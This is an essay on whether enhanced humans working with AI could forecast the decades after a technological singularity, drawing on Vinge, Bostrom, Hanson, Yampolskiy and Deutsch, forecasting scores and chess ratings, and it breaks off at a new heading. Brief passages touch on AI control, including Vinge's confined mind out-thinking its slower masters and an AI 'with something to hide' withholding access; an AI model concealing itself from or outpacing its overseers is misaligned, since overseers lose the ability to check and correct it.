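# Whether enhanced humans working with AI could foresee the decades after a technological singularity

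## What is said to be unforeseeable, and for whom

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. People who write about it disagree on when it will come, how fast things would move afterwards and whether it will come at all, but many of them believe that anyone living before it can know little or nothing of what follows. A common reply is that this holds only for people as they are now, and that humans who had amplified their own intelligence and worked closely with advanced AI would find the twenty to fifty years after the singularity (the post-singularity decades) about as foreseeable as earlier generations found the decades ahead of them. To judge that reply, one has to know exactly what is said to be unforeseeable and for whom.

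### Vinge's wall

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, combined these ideas. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He gave a version of the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), to a NASA symposium that March. In its abstract, he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

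Vinge counted four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as superhuman entities. The link between person and computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years because hardware had been improving steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

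Vinge used a comparison with animals to explain why the world after the singularity would be hard to foresee. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because every experiment has to happen in the real world. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He offered only analogies for what the world would look like a month or two into that regime.

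Vinge reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that their most careful extrapolations soon ran into things they could not know. Their testimony deserves some weight because they have practice at imagining futures. But it is about how hard it has become to write a convincing story, and it falls far short of proving that nobody can know anything about what lies beyond the wall.

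In the same essay, Vinge himself guessed at what might follow the singularity, including minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, selves that copy and merge, human extinction, and lifetimes without a fixed end. Five years later, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two sentences, which make a much milder claim than that of a wall blocking foresight. He wrote that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

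The milder version came out of an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised. He invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and an open argument followed on the Extropians mailing list for two weeks in September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the commentaries. Hanson had begged Vinge to disavow the word "unknowable". After reading Vinge's replies, he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean it literally, though he noticed that Vinge still liked to use it (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*). Indeed, Vinge wrote in those replies that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

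### Three claims in one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the thirteen, and he used his commentary to take the word apart. He found three separate claims in it:

- **Verticality**: progress becomes so fast that a graph of it would rise almost straight up.
- **Superintelligence**: minds come into existence that far surpass the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field.
- **Unpredictability**: useful knowledge of the post-singularity world is impossible to have beforehand.

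Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe that progress would go vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the result would be unpredictable, but he did not make clear whether all three belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two happened and people had foreseen the result tolerably well, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question. The substantive question is whether unpredictability follows from the other two claims, and it does not.

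Neither speed nor superior intelligence alone makes forecasting impossible. A very fast process can still follow a known rule, as compound interest does at any rate, although its speed makes forecasts go out of date sooner. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expected competing agents, if there were several, to behave partly as economic reasoning would predict. Either forecast may be doubted, but his logical point still holds that forecasts about a fast, superintelligent world are not inherently absurd.

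Concluding that a fast, superintelligent world would be unpredictable requires a further premise, roughly that a lesser mind can anticipate nothing that matters about a greater one. That premise may be true, but it needs its own argument. Hanson had contended that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only considerations that made the opposite view more intuitive to him.

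Unpredictability can also arise without superintelligence. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, thought that nobody had a relevant model of modern civilisation even in 1998, and that for most people the point of unpredictability had therefore already arrived.

Bostrom also had a practical objection. If people became convinced that they could know nothing about the post-singularity world, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell what any present action would lead to. In *The Future of Humanity*, he grants that predictions about technical and social developments are notoriously unreliable, but calls it misguided to think that planners can or should do without them.

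Vinge's explanation of the term "singularity" leaves more room for foresight than the image of a wall does. He told his commentators that he had borrowed it from general relativity, where it marks the point at which a simple model breaks down and theorists need a more elaborate one. If a technological singularity is only a breakdown of this kind, someone with a better model might see further.

### A wall only for the unenhanced

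The best-known answer comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that before the middle of the twenty-first century, technology would advance so fast that its growth would look vertical. The growth rates would remain finite, but the changes would seem to tear the fabric of human history. He specified that this would be "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity".

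The qualification assumes that people will merge with their technology. Progress that looks vertical to an observer whose abilities stay fixed would look closer to ordinary to one whose abilities rise with it. Kurzweil was describing how change would look to people living through it, which has little to do with whether they could predict it. Enhanced people might follow each change easily as it happened and still have no idea what the next decades would bring.

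Kurzweil is the person most responsible for the idea that the singularity limits foresight only for unenhanced people, but he also thought they could foresee something of what follows it. In the *Epilogue* of the same book, Kurzweil (2005) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which light cannot escape, and asked how present brains could imagine the thoughts of a civilisation with incomparably more computing power. He answered that physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and that present-day thinking is likewise good enough for "meaningful insights" into what follows the singularity.

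In *The Technological Singularity*, a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reported a more hopeful view held by many enthusiasts. They regard intelligence amplification as a safe and comforting path, because the singularity might be as "transparent and navigable" as past technological revolutions to someone who is becoming smarter and smarter. Intelligence amplification is Vinge's term for routes that build on human minds. It covers cognitive enhancement (raising a person's mental abilities by drugs, genetics, implants or other changes to the brain) and teams of humans and computers that can do more together than the human could alone. In 1993 he thought that one such team, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

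The enthusiasts set a lower bar in that sentence than it seems. They ask only that the next technological revolution be no harder to understand than past ones, which the people who lived through them did not understand especially well.

Vinge still had reservations. He said extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though it might come gradually instead. He also doubted that the biological part would last in combinations of people and networks, because it stops at a few billion individuals while the machine part has far more room to grow. He did grant that people and their near-term enhancements are here first, so they can keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. He kept to his predicted dates for the singularity, but said nobody knew more in 2010 than in 1993 about the world after it, because the intelligence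 of the top players would be beyond us.

Vinge lists close human-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the intellect among the causes of the singularity, which is a further problem for the hopeful version of the thesis. If enhancement keeps a person level with the most capable minds of the period, that person is one of the superhuman intelligences whose arrival Vinge was writing about, and the thesis becomes a claim that superintelligences could foresee a world of superintelligences. Perhaps they could, but humans have always lived among minds of similar ability and have not found human history easy to foresee. If enhancement stops well short of that level, the person is cleverer than anyone now alive but still faces minds that are cleverer again. The thesis is interesting only if it specifies how much enhancement it assumes.

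By 2010 he had also changed his favourite comparison, from the rise of humans among the animals to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. He thought the coming era might see as much variety in decades. On that picture, amplified humans would be one lineage among many strange ones, and someone who kept up with other amplified humans would not necessarily keep up with the rest.

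### Whose horizon

Whether the future past a singularity is unforeseeable depends on who is trying to foresee it, as Bostrom pointed out a year before Hanson's exchange. Dan Clemmensen had defined the singularity on a mailing list as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this definition made the singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment. If he found some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, then by Clemmensen's definition the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power were growing explosively. He proposed keeping "singularity" for the growth and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon".

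Chislenko made the same point, independently or nearly so. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, can be crossed at many points and keeps receding as one approaches. He also remarked that every prediction involves an observer estimating selected quantities a certain time ahead. For this report, that is the most useful remark in the exchange, because the claim that "the future is unforeseeable" doesn't specify who is predicting, from when, how far ahead or about what.

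The claim that the decades after a singularity are unforeseeable could apply to at least three different people. Suppose, for illustration, that the singularity comes in 2040 and the question is whether humans will own most of the world's wealth in 2065.

| Forecaster | Forecasts in | Years ahead | Post-singularity history to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person today | 2026 | 39 | None |
| An enhanced person on the eve | 2039 | 26 | None |
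| An enhanced person living through the period | 2060 | 5 | 20 years |

The thesis is strongest for the enhanced person of 2060, who has a better mind, a short period to forecast, and two decades of records of how the new kinds of mind have behaved. Chislenko similarly thought that change would keep outpacing people without augmentation, while research conglomerates might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system.

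Most of the advantage in the bottom row, however, comes from making the forecast in 2060 rather than from enhancement. Anybody in that year would have the twenty years of records (if they could read them) and would have to forecast only five years ahead. To measure what enhancement contributes, we would need to compare enhanced and ordinary forecasters in 2060 on the same question. Whether the period is as foreseeable as earlier ones is a separate question, which would require comparing five-year forecasts made in 2060 with five-year forecasts made in, say, 1990. People who defend the thesis seldom say which comparison they intend.

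The enhanced person forecasting in 2039, on the eve of the singularity, has a harder job because there is no post-singularity record and the minds that will shape 2065 do not exist yet. Vinge's concession about keeping up with early events helps this forecaster with 2041 and perhaps 2045, but not obviously with 2065. Vinge also thought that amplification might develop slowly and then turn explosive, in which case the forecaster cannot foresee even their own future abilities.

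Even if enhanced humans working with AI in 2060 can forecast 2065 well, their forecasts will not be available in 2026, so the thesis barely helps someone who asks today what 2065 will be like. It does offer a little comfort, because a civilisation that will be able to see five years ahead can correct some of its mistakes, and today's planners need not settle everything now.

### What would count as foreseeing

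Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also wrote for Hanson, offered a sensible minimum standard for what counts as "foreseeable". Prediction rarely means certainty, so he called an event predictable if one does not assign equal probabilities to the different possible futures. The outcome of the 1996 American presidential election was not certain beforehand, but the available information made it reasonable to give Clinton a much higher probability than Dole. By this test, he found it ridiculous to claim that no useful predictions are possible about a world dominated by AI.

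Asking whether someone can give unequal probabilities to possible futures is a good response to the claim that nothing after the singularity can be foreseen, but the test is very easy to pass. Someone who is certain of everything without good reason passes it. The test also depends on how the possibilities are divided, because equal probabilities mean a half each if the options are that humans survive or do not, but a tenth each if the list has ten ways the century might go. Forecasters have two standard measures for telling good unequal probabilities from bad ones.

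Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Imagine ten yes-or-no statements about 2065, of which five turn out true. Ana knows nothing and gives each a probability of 50%. Her squared error is 0.25 every time, so her Brier score is 0.25. Ben gives 80% to five statements and 20% to the other five. Four of his five likely statements come true, and so does one of the unlikely ones. On eight statements his squared error is 0.04, on the remaining two it is 0.64, and the average is

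(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

Both are perfectly calibrated, since the statements Ana gave even chances came true half the time and those Ben gave an 80% chance came true four times in five. Only Ben knew anything, however, and the Brier score reflects this difference. Cleo picks the same five statements as Ben but declares them certain and the others impossible. Each of her two mistakes adds a full point to the total before averaging, so she scores 0.20. If she had been wrong on three statements, she would have scored 0.30, worse than Ana, but would still have easily passed Nielsen's test.

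A period is foreseeable to someone, then, to the extent that their probabilities reliably score better than a simple baseline, such as Ana's shrug or the assumption that nothing changes. Their forecast horizon for a given quantity is how far ahead they can predict it before their probabilities stop reliably beating that baseline. The thesis, which could in principle be checked, is then that on comparable questions, enhanced humans in the post-singularity decades would have as long a forecast horizon as ordinary humans had in earlier decades.

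The method can score only the questions that somebody thought to ask, so it leaves out any development that nobody yet has the concept for. A forecaster can answer every question well and still miss the development that mattered most.

That is one reason to distinguish prediction from understanding. Either is possible without the other. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney discussed the usual comparison of posthumans to humans as humans to insects. He agreed that insects understand nothing about people, but argued that they have working models of the parts of the world that concern them. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and is often right to. Lice and cockroaches have thrived in human society. People living among much greater minds might similarly be able to draw a few simple conclusions about those minds' behaviour without understanding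 the reasons for it. Bostrom likewise noted that one might know that a future civilisation will fill space with blissful experiences without having any idea what the bliss is like.

Nielsen pointed out that understanding without prediction is just as possible. A seismologist can explain an earthquake the morning after but could not have predicted the day. Enhancement seems likelier to help with understanding than with foresight. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, found it implausible that even people at the cutting edge, who continually revise their picture of the world, would be unable to follow the singularity as it happened. He may well be right, but following events is a different skill from foreseeing them. An enhanced person might grasp each new development within days, explain it to others and change plans accordingly, and still do no better than Ana on ten statements about the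 decade ahead. The period would then be navigable for that person in Vinge's sense, at least in its early years, without being transparent.

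## Whether a mind can predict a smarter mind

Vinge first met the problem of predicting a smarter mind as a fiction writer, when he tried to imagine an enhanced human. He never wrote the story he considered the important one, a sequel about the first amplified person. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the recollection that opens LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge adds that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. Others have since used his difficulty to argue that a mind cannot foresee what a smarter one will do.

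### The argument for opacity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, named the argument in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sorted writers on the singularity into three schools and put Vinge in the one he called the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as smart as it is. Yudkowsky placed himself in a different school. He also pointed out that predicting what 2099 will be like by extending present trends in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong claim.

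The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the strong claim as a theorem. According to Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. A later paper of his, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), repeats the proof, which is short:

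1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof reaches a contradiction only if the person predicts practically all of the smarter mind's decisions. When a chess player takes a strong opponent's queen and the opponent can take back, a beginner will usually guess the reply. A club player might guess seven of a grandmaster's moves in ten and still lose every game because of the other three. Yampolskiy grants that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible", but he thinks unpredictability limits how well such analysis can do, especially when a superintelligence acts in a novel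 domain. The proof still doesn't rule out forecasts that reliably beat a simple baseline, which is all that foreseeability requires.

The proof also needs a hard enough domain, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, where a child who has memorised the best replies knows as much as anyone could about how a superintelligence would play.

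A reader commenting on the Arbital entry pointed out a different weakness in step 3. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran a program that someone with enough paper could work through by hand, predicting its exact move without being any good at chess. The entry's claim is limited to people predicting the moves "without machine aid". That exception is large here, because enhanced humans working with AI would have machine aid.

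Running a copy of an AI gives only limited help in predicting what the AI will decide. The copy reaches the decision sooner than the original only if it runs faster, and it also needs to face the same situation. That is easy to arrange with a chess position, but to predict what an AI will do in 2065 this way, one would first have to know what the world will look like to that AI in 2065.

### Predicting the result without the moves

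Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, because doing so would have required them to play chess as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win. LessWrong uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this situation, in which we become less confident about an agent's exact actions as it gets smarter, but more confident about their outcome.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, someone whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

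1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With a lead of 400 points, the formula gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points, it gives 1/1.01, or 0.99.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Expected Brier score of a forecast of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that there are no draws and that the forecaster uses the expected score as the probability of a win. Between equal players, the forecaster does no better than someone who always says 50%. With a gap of 800 points, the forecast is nearly perfect, even though the weaker player is worse at predicting the stronger one's next move than at smaller gaps.

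The forecaster in this example doesn't need to understand chess, because the ratings come from the results of earlier games. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such record, so a person forecasting just before the singularity would have to guess how big the gap in ability is. Such guesses can go wrong. In March 2016, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had won two games of a match against a top Go professional, Yudkowsky wrote that its games looked even to human players although the machine won in the end, and he took this to be a feature of superhuman play. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. In a note to his post, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), he conceded that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the post, and that we might not know for several years what truly superhuman Go looks like.

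LessWrong also has a thought experiment that shows how odd Vingean uncertainty is. On every turn, a forecaster writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. Like Ana's, these probabilities can be perfectly calibrated without any knowledge, for instance 5% for each of 20 legal moves. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the forecaster's probabilities. On any single turn, the forecaster assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet should expect to lose to Deep Blue and could well hope to beat RandomBlue.

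If Deep Blue makes a move that the forecaster thought unlikely, the move is probably better than it looked, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one at random. Real forecasters need separate beliefs about moves and results because they can't follow every line of play to its end, as a reasoner with unlimited computing power could.

I think anyone who writes year-by-year scenarios of the decades after a singularity should worry about leaving out good moves that they could not think of themselves. The usual method is to guess what the most capable AIs would probably do first, then what they would probably do next, and so on to 2065. Each guess may be as good as a human can make it, but together the guesses describe a world run by RandomBlue, a hypothetical chess program that picks its moves at random according to a human's estimate of how likely Deep Blue is to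 play each one. It may be better to begin with what the AIs want and how capable they are, and to forecast the end state directly.

### Knowing what the other mind wants

Forecasters can predict the outcome of smarter AIs' actions only if they know what the AIs want. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can foresee the result of Kasparov's chess game because he knows Kasparov is trying to win. He compares this to having a friend drive him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport.

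A passenger who doesn't know the destination can't predict the turns or where the trip will end. A better driver is then harder to predict, because a better driver can reach more places. LessWrong's entry on the event horizon thesis makes the same exception for known goals: if we can predict what a superintelligence will aim for, we can predict that it will probably achieve that goal, whatever method it uses.

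We can infer some things about a mind even when we don't know its goal. If we found a giant, well-designed alien machine, we could guess that its superconducting cables were for moving electrical energy efficiently, even if we didn't know what the energy was for. We could then conclude that the builders were clever and used energy, but not what they will do with the neighbouring planets.

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that truly intelligent machines would have fixed goals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that a chess program plays well because its designers have confined it to one unchangeable goal. He thinks an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can create new explanations as people do, could learn to win at chess but could also choose not to. It could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting continuation, or invent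 a new game. If he is right, the Deep Blue example is a poor guide to the minds that would matter most after a singularity. His view is contestable, since a machine might invent new ways to pursue a goal it never changes. But anyone who predicts outcomes from a machine's goals has to show that those goals will be known and stable.

Even if we know a smarter mind's goal and the goal is stable, we can predict only the part of the future that the goal is about. A person playing chess against Deep Blue can be nearly certain of losing, but not of whether any rooks will be left on the board at the end. If the most capable AIs of 2040 reliably wanted to eliminate disease, we could forecast good health in 2065 with some confidence. But whether humans would own most of the world's wealth would be a by-product of how the AIs pursued that goal, so to forecast it we would have to guess their individual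 actions.

### Minds that can understand anything

Hanson challenged the argument for opacity by rejecting Vinge's comparison of humans among posthumans to goldfish among humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not simply because they are far less intelligent. Our best theories of language, logic and computation, he said, sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, from far more restricted ones. He considered humans already general, so he thought our ability to understand the general nature of another mind depends mainly on how much we know about minds. He allowed that understanding the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us. He also noted that groups of people already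 understand things that no single member does.

In July 1998, a few months before Hanson published the commentaries, Damien Sullivan made the same point using programming languages. Another member of the mailing list had asked whether it was presumptuous to suppose that nothing could be smarter than the "bipedal ape". Sullivan answered that it was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future computer language will be able to compute more than existing ones can. All known languages above a fairly modest threshold, called Turing-completeness, can compute the same things, though some take much longer. He expected the difference between humans and posthumans to be like that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He had seen no evidence of a difference in kind above the human level, which he compared to the difference between a computer and a wristwatch.

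Deutsch argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can equalise both. He points out that people have used technology to help them think since the invention of writing and tallying. On this view, it is a mistake to worry that AGIs might be to humans as humans are to insects.

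If Deutsch is right, enhanced humans would need only added speed and memory. The Scientific American column *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, regardless of whether they could understand black holes. It agrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that some aspects of reality might be beyond us just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. As further evidence, it says that most physicists cannot make sense of quantum mechanics.

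The quantum example is also a case of prediction without understanding. According to the same column, physicists accepted quantum theories because the theories predict experimental results with extraordinary accuracy.

Deutsch himself does not claim that being able to understand an AGI's thoughts makes it possible to predict them. In the essay where he argues that humans can think anything an AGI can think, he writes that an AGI's choices will be hard to predict without running it, and that nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never come to think. Universality therefore lets an enhanced person follow a superintelligence's reasoning once someone has explained it, but doesn't provide that reasoning in advance.

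### Fast dogs

Vinge had already challenged the idea that speed and memory are enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If it would not, then speeding up a human mind may not make it strongly superhuman either.

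Hanson and Deutsch can fairly reply that a dog's mind is not general. The example suggests that speed cannot make a restricted mind general, but it is little evidence about a mind that already is. The disagreement is about whether there is another threshold above the human one, and no one has a good way to find out. The high bandwidths and merging selves that Vinge expected of strongly superhuman minds sound like improvements in memory and communication, which is what Deutsch would predict. But a mind below a threshold may be able to imagine only improvements on what it already has, as a chimpanzee trying to imagine language might think only of louder calls.

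The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters for enhancement because many imagined enhancements produce only the weak kind. Uploading, for example, means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that its most conservative form gives weak superhumanity, because the people run faster but do not themselves become much greater. They would look superhuman from outside, but if strong superhumanity exists, they would face it much as we would, only faster.

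In his replies to the commentators, Vinge also took seriously a less extreme kind of superhuman mind. Its conscious, deciding part was not much deeper than a human's, but its intuition was extraordinarily good because a vast amount of sorting and comparing went on unconsciously. A human could probably hold a sensible conversation with it about its plans. Its choices would still be hard to predict, since they would depend on information that never reached even its own conscious part.

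Even if speed and memory are the only limits, they are severe ones. Finney described Deep Blue as able to look at billions of chess positions. Someone who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 1,900 years to get through a billion of them. This person could in principle work out what Deep Blue was going to play, but not within a human lifetime. Vinge gives the example of a mind confined by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one minute, the prisoner can do as much thinking as the masters do in nearly two years.

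Deutsch would answer that technology can give the slower party the same speed. Perhaps it can, but predicting by emulation takes a lot of computation. A person with the same speed and memory as one AI could at best emulate that AI as fast as it ran, without getting ahead of it and with no capacity left for anything else. Staying a year ahead of a million such AIs that trade and argue with each other would take well over a million times that capacity. Nobody predicts human societies by emulating every brain in them, and enhanced people would not predict AI societies that way either. They would need shortcuts of the kind that economists and historians look for, and universality does not guarantee that good ones exist.

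### What four grandmasters learned

There is a little experimental evidence on how much people can learn from a mind that is better than theirs in one domain. The chess program AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, without human supervision, so it may have learned things about chess that no human knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from the program. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at solving them. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

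This supports Hanson's guess that people could learn concepts developed by other minds. A player who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts and can find the right move in a position that calls for it should also be better at predicting AlphaZero's move there. How well someone can predict a smarter mind is a matter of degree, and teaching probably improved the players' predictions in this case.

Four people are a very small sample, however, and because these four were among the best players in the world, the result provides almost no evidence about what an ordinary player could learn. Improving on positions that illustrate a concept also falls far short of matching AlphaZero over a whole game, where nobody tells the player when a new concept applies. And success with some concepts doesn't show how much of the program's knowledge people could ever absorb.

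The researchers studying AlphaZero had easier conditions than a forecaster of the post-singularity decades could expect. Chess has fixed rules, AlphaZero's goal is known, and the researchers had access to the program itself. An AI company might give outsiders the same access to its best system, but a rival government or an AI with something to hide probably would not.

### Keeping up with something that moves

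Years before Kurzweil, Sullivan attributed much of the bewilderment to standing still while others progress, as when isolated hunter-gatherers meet an industrial society. In September 1998 Michael Lorrey extended the idea on the same mailing list. He argued that approaching the singularity amplifies our intelligence, so our ability to imagine future possibilities should grow too, and the singularity therefore "is ALWAYS in the future". This is probably the clearest early statement of the view that the singularity blocks prediction only for unenhanced people.

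Both assume that people's abilities grow about as fast as the things they are trying to foresee. The Elo formula shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an AI is 800 points ahead of a person in some contest, and enhancement gives the person 300 points. If the AI does not improve, the person's expected score rises from 0.01 to about 0.05. If the AI also gains 300 points, the score stays at 0.01. If it gains 600, the score falls to about 0.002.

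If AI progress stalled, or if people agreed to leave the leading systems unchanged for a while, each improvement in human ability would let people predict more of those systems' moves. But if the AIs improved at the same rate as people, enhancement would preserve whatever foresight people started with.

Deutsch believes that humans and AGIs will think at similar speeds, because the hardware that speeds up AGIs will speed up human thought too. He may be right about uploaded minds, but biological brains are harder to upgrade. Vinge suggested in 1993 that a high-bandwidth connection between brain and computer might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming. A forecaster enhanced this way would need about twenty years to grow up, and their interface would have been designed before they were born.

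People who did keep pace would face a new uncertainty about themselves. According to the Arbital entry, an agent that modifies itself or builds a successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the result will do. Somebody choosing their next enhancement is in the same position. They may have good reason to think that their later self will care about the same things and reason well about them, which is a forecast of outcomes. But they can't know what that self will decide, because if they could, they would already be able to make the same decisions.

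Learning from the leading AIs also takes time. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, and Schut and colleagues reported their experiment six years later. The delay did no harm in chess, because the rules had not changed. But if an enhanced person needed even a year to absorb what the leading AI of 2050 knew, a newer AI might be making the decisions by the time they finished.

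## How much foresight greater human intelligence would add

An enhanced person might follow a smarter mind's reasoning and still forecast poorly. People already differ widely in intelligence, so we can check whether more intelligent people predict events better, and by how much.

### What a two-year tournament found

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, beat the others two years in a row. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of its volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average,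 and volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time.

The volunteers all had a university degree and were cleverer than most people. Before forecasting, they took a short form of Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns in shapes. Psychologists use it to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The volunteers averaged 8.56 out of 12, while first-year students at the University of Toronto had averaged 7.07.

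The tournament used a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, Ana's shrug of 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53 on the whole set of questions, and the volunteers averaged 0.30. Their differences in accuracy also lasted. The 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed more than half a standard deviation ahead of the 100 worst for the rest of the two years. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread. On the IQ scale it is 15 points.)

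The table gives the correlation of several characteristics with accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the characteristic predicted accuracy perfectly, and 0 that it did not help predict accuracy. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in accuracy that the characteristic could account for by itself.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy | Share by itself |
|---|---|---|
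| Updating (forecasts made per question) | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 | 9% |
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. A model that combined all of these characteristics, and used several intelligence tests instead of one, accounted for about 41% of the differences between forecasters.

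Other studies also link intelligence to better forecasting. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a later summary by the project's team (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues), reports that among thousands of forecasters, the better ones were more intelligent and knew more about politics. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of another tournament.

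Updating forecasts looks like the most valuable habit by far, but it is different from foresight. A person who revises a forecast the week before the deadline has more news to go on and a shorter period to predict. When Mellers and colleagues refitted their model to each person's first forecast alone, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Frequent updating keeps people abreast of events, which would make the decades after a singularity more manageable, but it does little to improve a first guess about 2065.

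### One, two or three standard deviations

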